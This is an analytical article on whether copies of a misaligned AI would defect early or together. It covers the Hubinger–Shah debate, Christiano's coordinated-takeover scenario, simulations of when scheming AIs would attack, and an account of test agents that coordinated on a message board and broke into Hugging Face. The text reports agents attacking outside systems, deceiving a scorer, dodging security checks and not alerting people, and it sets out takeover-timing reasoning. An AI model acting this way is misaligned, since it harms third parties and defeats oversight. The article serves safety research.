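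With a penalty of 10%, the self-directed type grows fastest, at 0.91 against 0.89 for genuine compliance. At 30%, genuine compliance grows fastest, at 0.87. At 90%, it falls to 0.82, below apparent compliance at 0.85, because the judges sometimes punish honest systems and a severe penalty makes each mistake more damaging. Genuine compliance grows fastest only when the penalty is between about 12.3% and 55.6%. If pretending reduced growth by 11% instead of 15%, no penalty would make genuine compliance the fastest-growing type. More accurate judges would widen the range, since most of the difficulty comes from their errors.

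The model also gives a reason why copies of one lineage might behave differently. Suppose a failure hits the whole lineage in 2% of generations, and people then restore only the copies that have helped them. If helping reduces a copy's growth by 5% in normal times, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when 40% of its copies help (0.02/0.05). The copies that don't help grow faster in normal times, and the helpful ones keep the lineage going after a failure. This result assumes that people identify the helpful copies perfectly, that the lineage can't restore itself, and that copies choose independently. If all the copies made the same choice each time, a mixed policy would normally lose its advantage.

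Neither paper provides evidence about AI systems in use. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and the farms in *Interactive Alignment* are part of a game designed to change rapidly. Both papers also build in heritable differences, which copies of one fixed model file do not have unless they share notes.

### Planning ahead, and a flaw in every copy

Tumour cells escape the immune system through chance changes and selection, not planning. An AI copy may be able to hide without earlier selection for hiding. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in the AISI test, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It may have done this without inheriting anything from an agent that had escaped detection before.

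Copies can also take one another into account. The agent that left messages for others apparently expected agents with the same task to read them. Cells exchange signals too, but a cell can't work out what another cell would do in its position. *Interactive Alignment* acknowledges this limit to its comparison with bacteria and uses a comparison with insurgents instead, who plan ahead and hide within a larger population. It suggests training agents to recognise harmful behaviour in other agents, preserve the evidence and report it to people. The same abilities could help misaligned copies conceal one another's mistakes, so the outcome would depend on the agents' goals.

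A driver mutation begins in a single cell, but if training leaves a misaligned aim in a model's weights, every copy has it from the start. No healthy copies of that model exist to compete with the faulty ones or serve as a baseline, so researchers would have to compare it with another model or an earlier version. But they need to examine the weights of only one copy, whereas a biopsy of healthy skin can miss a cancer a few centimetres away.

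## Would similar copies act together, or would one act too soon?

Copies that share a misaligned aim may still act on it at different times. Since 2020, AI safety researchers have argued about whether these differences would be large enough to produce an early defector.

### Hubinger's argument from similarity

Evan Hubinger argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems would probably be very alike, and that people would therefore be unlikely to get a warning from a misaligned one. His argument has four steps:

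1. Training a model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use or fine-tune a model that already exists. Those that build their own will copy a method that has worked before, because a failed training run is expensive.
2. The systems in use will therefore all be misaligned to about the same degree, or none of them will be.
3. Systems with similar aims and nearly the same weights can coordinate easily.
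4. A misaligned model that can hide its aim does better by waiting until an attempt is likely to succeed.

If all four steps hold, the copies either never defect or all defect together when people can no longer recover. The argument doesn't require fast progress or a single dominant company, since many organisations could develop AI slowly and still build similar systems. Hubinger accepted that a misaligned AI might act too soon if it expected a rival to move first or its developers to replace it. But if the rival or the replacement had similar aims, the AI would lose little by waiting.

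### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah disputed several of these steps in the same online discussion. He expected AI systems to share algorithms, but thought developers would fine-tune them on different data for different jobs, and that this would strongly affect how well aligned they were. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general model only directs it to a task and leaves its underlying aim unchanged. Betley and colleagues later fine-tuned models on insecure code, and their results support Shah on this point, at least for that generation of models.

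Shah also doubted that similarity makes coordination easy. Humans are built much alike but often fail to cooperate. Even identical systems can come into conflict if each cares mainly about itself. Hubinger thought copies could cooperate fairly well even if they were selfish in this way.

On the fourth step, Shah argued that a misaligned AI may get caught because it is bad at deception. It might also try a plan it expects to fail because it is about to be replaced, or researchers might expose it before it acts. He thought similarity between AIs would mainly reduce the chance that one exposes another. Hubinger thought it would also make failed plans rarer, because a coordinated defection is harder to bungle. If a model couldn't hide its deception, he thought its developers would probably notice during training and not release it.

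Hubinger and Shah disagreed partly because they defined a warning differently. Hubinger counted only obvious real-world harm caused by a released model, whereas Shah included laboratory findings that could convince experts. Hubinger agreed that similarity would hardly affect the chance of finding problems in the laboratory.

Shah thought that people would miss a warning only if AI abilities jumped suddenly. Another participant disagreed, arguing that AIs might learn to hide their aims and judge their chances before they became able to take over. They would then wait, much as mutinous sailors keep quiet until enough of the crew will join them. Shah accepted that there might never be a failed attempt to take over the world, but asked why AIs would not deceive people for smaller gains, as humans do.

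He gave rough probabilities for different warnings, assuming no sudden jump and no solution to misalignment by the time AIs could cause each level of harm. He put minor damage at 95%, acts comparable to crimes such as embezzlement at 90%, major destruction at 60% and a failed attempt to take over the world at 20%. These are guesses, but they show where people disagree. A copy that wants money or a high score today has a reason to defect on a small scale, but one whose aim depends on permanent control has much less reason to, since getting caught could ruin its chances.

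### Why failures might come together

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) considers a world in which AI systems write most code, run factories and data centres, and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. If one system misbehaves, the others can stop it or alert people, so acting alone is a losing strategy. Joining an attempted takeover makes sense only if enough others join too. Two situations can therefore be stable. Either every system behaves because it expects the others to behave, or every system rebels because it expects the others to rebel. Christiano compares this to a revolt or a coup.

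A war or another shock could shift the systems from one situation to the other by making it harder for people to respond. A few defections could do the same if they convince other systems that people are losing control.

Differences between the AIs would affect whether one acts alone or many act together. Suppose there are 1,000 AIs. One will act alone, another will join after seeing one act, a third after seeing two, and so on. The first defection then sets off all the rest. If the second AI instead waits until it has seen two others act, the first acts alone and people catch it. Near-identical copies might all wait for about the same number of others to act. If that number is 100, none will act until something convinces them all that 100 others are about to.

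Christiano also worries about how developers respond to small failures. If an AI breaks the server it runs on and developers train it not to, it may learn to behave well, or it may learn to avoid only the misbehaviour that people can detect and correct. After enough such training, the remaining misaligned systems might attempt only something too large to reverse. Immune attack has a similar effect on a tumour when it leaves behind the cells it recognises poorly.

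He thought such outcomes plausible but far from certain, with a probability in the tens of per cent. He expected that, if the danger is real, researchers would first find fairly convincing evidence of it in the laboratory. AIs with short-term aims might also fail early and locally, for instance by seizing a computer for 30 seconds to give themselves a reward.

### A thousand schemers and the worst forecaster

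The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, argues that if there are many misaligned AIs, one will probably act too soon. The title refers to a video-game player who charges into battle while his team is still planning. An AI that wants to take over must estimate how long it needs to prepare, which is very hard. It also can't wait indefinitely, because people may discover it or a stronger AI may arrive. The AI that most underestimates the time it needs will attack first.

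In titotal's simulation, 1,000 AIs each estimate how many years of preparation would give them a good chance of victory, say 80%. The correct answer is 10 years, and the estimates average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, so about 95% fall between 6 and 14. Only about one estimate in 740 is below 4 years, but among 1,000 AIs there is a 74% chance of at least one that low. The first attack most often comes at about 3.8 years, and on average at 3.5.

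With 10 AIs, titotal found the first attack most often came around 7.5 years. With three, there is a one in eight chance that none attacks before year 10, and about a 7% chance that the first attack comes at least four years too soon.

Another simulation released successively better AIs over five years. The preparation time they needed fell from 10 years to one, and the standard deviation of their estimates fell from three years to one. In half of 10,000 runs, the first attack came within 1.7 years, and it was typically 7.6 years premature. The early versions made larger errors in their estimates and had a head start.

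titotal also found a case in which the AIs won. Releases were spread over 50 years, the preparation needed fell from 100 years to one, and even the early estimates were off by only about 10%. The early versions were still preparing when much better ones arrived and attacked successfully. When titotal reduced the initial preparation time from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again.

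All these numbers are invented, as titotal says, and the result depends heavily on the most extreme estimates, for which nobody has data. Every AI might also wait until it was almost certain of victory, though titotal doubts this because an AI that expects people to replace it soon may prefer a poor chance of winning to no chance at all.

### When the copies share part of their error

titotal had in mind many different AIs, trained in different ways. Copies of one model would probably share some of their mistakes, which the simulation leaves out. The calculation below adds this and is not titotal's own.

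Let ρ be the share of the variance in the estimates that is common to all copies. The estimate of copy i is then

T_i = 10 + 2(√ρ C + √(1 − ρ) e_i)

C is a random error that all the copies share, and e_i is a separate error for each copy. Both follow a standard normal distribution, so each estimate still has a standard deviation of 2 years whatever the value of ρ. The lowest of 1,000 independent errors averages −3.24, while the shared error averages zero. The expected time of the first attempt is therefore

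10 − 2√(1 − ρ) × 3.24

The last two columns of the table give the chance that all 1,000 copies act before year 10, and the chance that none does.

| ρ | Expected first attempt (years) | Average lead over a typical copy (years) | All act too early | None acts too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 6.5 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 2.1 | 14% | 14% |
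| 0.99 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 37% | 37% |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

As the copies become more alike, the first attempt comes later and the others follow it sooner. The time between the first attempt and when a typical copy would act falls from more than six years at ρ = 0 to about eight months at ρ = 0.99, which leaves people less time to respond.

Similarity does not make the copies better forecasters, because they still share an error. At ρ = 0.99, if C is −1.5, all the copies attempt a takeover between about years 6.4 and 7.7, well before they are ready. If C is +1.5, none acts until about year 12.3, after more than two years of extra preparation. Near-identical copies are therefore unlikely to produce a lone early defector, but they may all act too soon.

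If all the copies acted too soon, the warning would be very visible, but their attempts might do harm. An attempt before year 10 is less likely to succeed but still could, and 1,000 simultaneous attempts might overwhelm people who could have stopped one. If the copies all act late, there may be no warning before an attempt that is likely to succeed.

The number of copies matters less than their similarity. At ρ = 0.9, increasing the number from 1,000 to a million brings the expected first attempt forward only from 7.9 years to 6.9.

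### How much error do real copies share?

Nobody has measured ρ for plans of this kind, but researchers have measured something similar on ordinary tasks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave the same questions to a model many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, so all its copies share it. Variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. In the timing calculation, the share of error that comes from variance corresponds roughly to 1 − ρ.

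The team tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The share of error due to variance rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The share was also higher among longer attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the rise. In one family of models, larger versions were more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

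Planning a takeover would presumably take long and difficult reasoning, so these results suggest that copies might disagree considerably about when to act. But in some tests the team also varied the worked examples in the prompt, which made the answers differ more. Most of the tasks also had known correct answers, and a model whose answers to chemistry questions vary may still have consistent goals.

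Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, question the measure, reporting that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size on the same data. They add that answers can vary because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. To avoid both problems, they wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, including one about what the model would do if it could copy itself to servers outside its developers' control. They asked each question 20 times and had another model group the answers into incompatible positions.

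Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave an average of about 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of questions. But 20 answers would probably miss rare behaviour. If one copy in 1,000 would answer differently, a set of 20 has only a 2% chance of including one, while a company running 10,000 copies should expect to have about ten.

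Models that researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave were much less consistent. When Graham and colleagues asked a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code who it was, its 20 answers described five incompatible identities. When they asked about unintended goals, one answer was that it sought maximum power, and another was that it wanted to improve the world, even if that meant breaking rules. A misaligned model this inconsistent would probably reveal its misalignment quickly.

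A model that became misaligned during ordinary training might not be so erratic. In a small number of trials, Graham and colleagues mixed harmless data into the training of politically slanted models, and the models' consistency returned to normal. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for a consistently misaligned one.

### Testing the simulation's assumptions

titotal's AIs each decide independently. Driver mutations in healthy skin also arise separately in different cells, but in the devils' contagious tumours every lineage already behaves as a cancer. Copies of a language model probably fall between these extremes. A copy that lasts only a few hours also can't schedule an attack for ten years' time, and can decide only whether to act now. Each new run would make that decision afresh, which gives chance more opportunities to produce a hasty copy, unless every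 run makes the same mistake.

The simulated AIs also don't communicate. If 1,000 copies with independent errors averaged their estimates, the standard deviation would fall from 2 years to about 0.06, and they could all act almost exactly on time. Similarly, when Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers of up to 32 runs of o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, while bias did not change. Communication could therefore eliminate the lone early defector without correcting the error the copies share. In *Neurospora*, fusion likewise turned separately founded colonies into one population.

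Communication is also risky for the AIs, because people may see the messages. titotal adds that an AI might gain by betraying the others, and that even a minority of irrational AIs could undermine the trust of the rest.

Other copies might also restrain the hasty ones, as in the second matching, where a misaligned group corresponds to the body. Mutant clones in the mouse oesophagus similarly displaced early tumours. If other copies stopped a random 90% of attempts before people noticed, the first visible attempt would come from what is effectively a group of 100, and at ρ = 0 its expected time would move from 3.5 years to 5.0. Even if they stopped 99%, it would come at about 7 years, still well before year 10. Restraint would have to be almost perfect to remove the warning entirely, unless the copies were also very similar.

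The same calculation applies if nobody restrains the hasty copies but people notice only one failed attempt in ten. The other nine might leave as little trace as an elephant cell that kills itself. titotal also suggests that the worst forecaster may be bad at attacking, and that people may conclude from its feeble attempt that AI is harmless. titotal thinks a series of increasingly serious attacks would correct this mistake. Such a series requires some variation among the AIs, because copies that all act together would not produce one.

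### Would people act on a warning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of more advanced AI, think warnings may come but achieve little. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they argue that an AI far more intelligent than humans would not act so clumsily that people could stop it. Any warning would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, so people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say the danger was human misuse and the world needed better AI to defend against it.

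Repeated warnings may also lose their effect. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most people ignored it when AI models lied and tried to escape in laboratory tests. They expect people to dismiss slightly more competent attempts as old news. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post in favour of a halt, attributes the demand for more evidence partly to the large gap between the harm AI has caused and the harm it might cause.

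titotal is more optimistic about how people would respond. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl accident slowed the growth of nuclear power. Yudkowsky and Soares give the COVID-19 pandemic as a counterexample. Scientists still disagree about whether it began with a laboratory leak, but even that possibility did not lead governments around the world to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. They accept that a small disaster can provoke a strong reaction, and note that the United States invaded Iraq after the 2001 attacks partly because some officials already wanted to. In their view, a warning about AI would help most if governments had already prepared a response.

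Developers also have to understand what went wrong. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers identified the probable cause and redesigned the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it. If Christiano is right about how models may respond to such retraining, it could make the next warning less likely.

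## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: agents that joined and agents that refused

In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents had the chance to join an attack that none of their developers wanted. Nearly all of them ran on one of two models, and most left a record of their reasoning, so researchers could see how copies with the same weights split between joining and refusing.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without open internet access. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from these tests broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied private data and code.

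*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents wrote and did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August.

### How many joined, and out of how many

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used a message board that agents had improvised on a shared internal system. They sent one another over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 agents joined the attack, which is a small number compared with all the agents launched but a large one compared with those that used the board.

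| Group | Size | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents in the tests | At least tens of thousands | Probably under 4% |
| Agents that used the board between 8 and 13 July | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board at least four hours before the attack began | 533 | Over 90% |

The first row best shows how often an agent in these tests ended up attacking Hugging Face. Most of the agents that did not attack never found the board, so they did not refuse anything. The last row shows what agents did once they were in contact with the attackers. The middle row is harder to interpret because some of the 1,200 agents had stopped running before the attack began. In all these figures, an agent counts as joining even if it took part only briefly.

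About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against cyber misuse turned off. Wijk and colleagues had 1,196 transcripts from agents that used the board, 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from Sol. If those shares apply to the 700 attackers, about 665 of the internal model's agents joined the attack (62%) and about 35 of Sol's did (29%). The internal model's agents seem to have joined about twice as often, although the two groups may have differed in how long they ran and when they started.

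### Impossible tasks, instructions and training

Agents with the same weights had different tasks, and this largely determined which of them found the board. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that a model had solved. Agents also took part more often when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer. An agent with an easy task might well have taken part too if it had received an impossible one.

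After the incident, OpenAI ran the same kind of test again, this time with the instructions and software it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, this could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. A model's good record in one setting may therefore not carry over to another.

But the weights had also changed in a way that made the attack more likely. During training, some agents had solved tasks by probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and training had rewarded them for it. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model and found that such probing became more common as the run went on. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Every later copy of the model started with the resulting weights, much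 as a child inherits a germ-line mutation.

### How aims spread between agents

OpenAI concluded that messages from other agents had "caused those models to deviate from their goal". It lists this as one of three causes of the incident, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence.

It is less clear how far the agents' goals changed. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of the 100, 97 wanted access to the system that would score their work, or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The categories overlap, and nobody checked the classifications in detail, but the results suggest that most agents still wanted to pass their own test and joined the attack to do so.

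Agents also took on work from one another. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to that agent. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, which may explain why they accepted requests from unfamiliar agents on an unofficial one.

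Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others by running experiments that could end their run or ruin their result. The other agents learned from the outcome. Recruiters looked for volunteers that had little of their computing budget left or believed they had already spoiled their task. One agent with a large budget hesitated, then decided that it had little left to lose. Another had promised to run such an experiment but tried to put it off for two hours. A third agent pressed it to keep its promise, and it apparently gave in.

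This looks like the sacrifice of a skin cell, but training in collaboration is a more likely cause than selection for helping relatives. The agents were not entirely selfless, though. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment withdrew from its own attempt because it might have failed its task. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agents free-riding by encouraging others to do the shared work while pursuing only their own.

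Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were working against Hugging Face. One agent then found a way to read files on the company's servers, and participation rose to over 90% during the day.

The 700 attackers' decisions were therefore not independent. The same was true in AISI's 122 runs, where later agents reused what an earlier one had left. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack. If they can't communicate, about one will attack on average. If they can, and 90% join as soon as anyone starts, there is a 70% chance of an attack with about 1,080 participants and a 30% chance of none. Communication raises the average number of attackers from about one to about 755 without making any agent more likely to start an attack.

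### Agents that objected or held back

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues checked 10 to 30 transcripts and found none in which an agent concluded that breaking into Hugging Face was part of the test. Some agents asked themselves whether the attack was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One acknowledged that it was out of scope and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

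One agent refused completely. It saw signs that another agent had uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, judged this malicious and decided to avoid it. A second agent had stolen access that would have let it restart or delete some of Hugging Face's machines. It did neither, on ethical grounds, but kept using the access in other ways.

In a third case, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, using email credentials from a system the agents had broken into. It asked the board for consent, but dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access to something. The agent that vetoed the plan was apparently the same one that found the way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, so an agent could object to one kind of wrongdoing and still take a leading part in another.

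That veto is the clearest case of an objection changing another agent's behavior, and it stopped only one email. The investigators don't describe any agent leaving the attack because another had refused.

They also searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert people. They found between three and six that considered doing so, but none that did. Some of these agents thought reporting was not their task. Others saw no user or other person they could tell, but did not look for a way to reach one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, where only other agents were likely to read them.

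The search found no reports in 1,300 transcripts. If the agents had decided independently and the search had missed nothing, the true reporting rate would probably be below about 0.23%. At that upper limit, a group of 10,000 agents would be expected to produce 23 reports. But these agents influenced one another, so a larger group might produce no more reports than this one did. The result might also have been different if the agents had had an easy way to contact a person.

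The single complete refusal does not show how often agents refused, because none of the investigators' twelve searches across all the transcripts looked specifically for refusals. Over 90% of the 533 agents already on the board joined, so at most about 53 of that group stayed out, and some of those may have been busy with something else rather than refusing.

### From the first note to the discovery

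The behaviour began two months before the attack. On 8 May, during training, an agent that could not open the files its task required tried to get internet access through a shared software store. It failed, but left a file there. On 12 May, another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Others found such notes the next day and began to reply. (OpenAI later found one earlier file, from 20 April, but the note of 12 May was the first known message.)

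People noticed parts of what followed several times.

| Date | Who noticed | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using the board, and forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security staff | An alert about scanning of the internal network | Linked it to ExploitGym and the board, but advised that the test need not stop |
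| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff | A crash caused by the agents' heavy traffic, then signs of a break-in | Took the store offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion into its systems | Shut the agents out, and announced the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | An alert about unusual account activity | Stopped the ExploitGym runs |
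| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The same stolen credentials in both companies' investigations | Recognised that they were probably investigating the same attack |

By 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents had created a new message board. The rebuild had deleted their old messages, but the model still tended to look for such a channel.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

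The detection lag depends on what counts as detection. A team at OpenAI saw the message board about two weeks after the first note. The attack began on the 60th day, and OpenAI connected its agents with it 69 days after the first note. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not understand the importance of the messages in early July, and it accepts that some early signs could have prompted a faster response. It estimates that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

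The attack ended partly because a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at around 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis ranked as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that some outside process ended their runs. This removed the most active attackers about a day before Hugging Face shut out the rest.

### Limits of the evidence

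Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them. Nearly all of their data came from 7 July or later. They could not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour had developed in training, so the account of the training runs comes only from OpenAI. They also couldn't run experiments on the internal model, because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

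OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without a note in the text. Their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained actions that agents had falsified. All the falsifications they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones.

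The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to search and summarise it. These agents made errors, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, their summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators worry that their account may therefore be too generous to the attackers. They found no specific case of Sol lying to them, but doubt they would have noticed one.

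Within these limits, the investigators found no evidence of a long-term hidden aim. The agents often tried to deceive the automated scorer and to avoid security checks that blocked their next step, but rarely considered how to hide from people. OpenAI's own search for severe deception had found nothing notable by the time of the investigation, but it was not complete.

### The incident under the two matchings

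Under the first matching, OpenAI and its systems are the body and the misbehaving agents are the cheater cells. These cheaters appeared early and left plenty of evidence. In May, two months before they seriously harmed anyone else, they were writing readable notes on OpenAI's own system. This was the kind of warning people hope to get from early defectors, but OpenAI's staff treated several signs as separate technical problems. They recognised the wider pattern only after the agents had attacked another company.

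Rebuilding the software store also left the source of the problem in place, as removing a tumour does when every cell in the patient carries the same dangerous mutation. In late July, OpenAI shut down the internal model, locked away its weights and stopped training the models derived from it. Shutting down the model would not have dealt with everything the agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model had found material from the earlier break-ins and used it to regain high-level access to OpenAI's systems.

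Under the second matching, the agents on the board are the body, and the copies that refused or objected are the cheaters. None of these copies warned a person. Every warning OpenAI received came from side effects of the agents' activity, such as network scanning, a crash and unusual account use. The number of agents also helped with detection, because their combined traffic caused the crash that led staff to discover the break-in of early July.

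The agents did some policing of one another, mainly to protect shared work from careless members. They could ask others to wait, claim responsibility for a system or veto a plan. These rules worked unevenly. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied. After some agents posted under the wrong names, at least 19 adopted digital signatures to prove who had written a message.

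Wijk and colleagues report no attempt to punish or silence the agent that refused. One agent considered keeping a technique from the others, apparently because their using it might lead people to fix the weakness, and this was the closest any agent came to restraining hasty copies. But these agents were trying to pass a test and seldom thought about human observers. The argument that copies would all defect at once is about models that wait because exposure would ruin their plans. Copies of such a model would have a much stronger reason to stop one another from giving them away.
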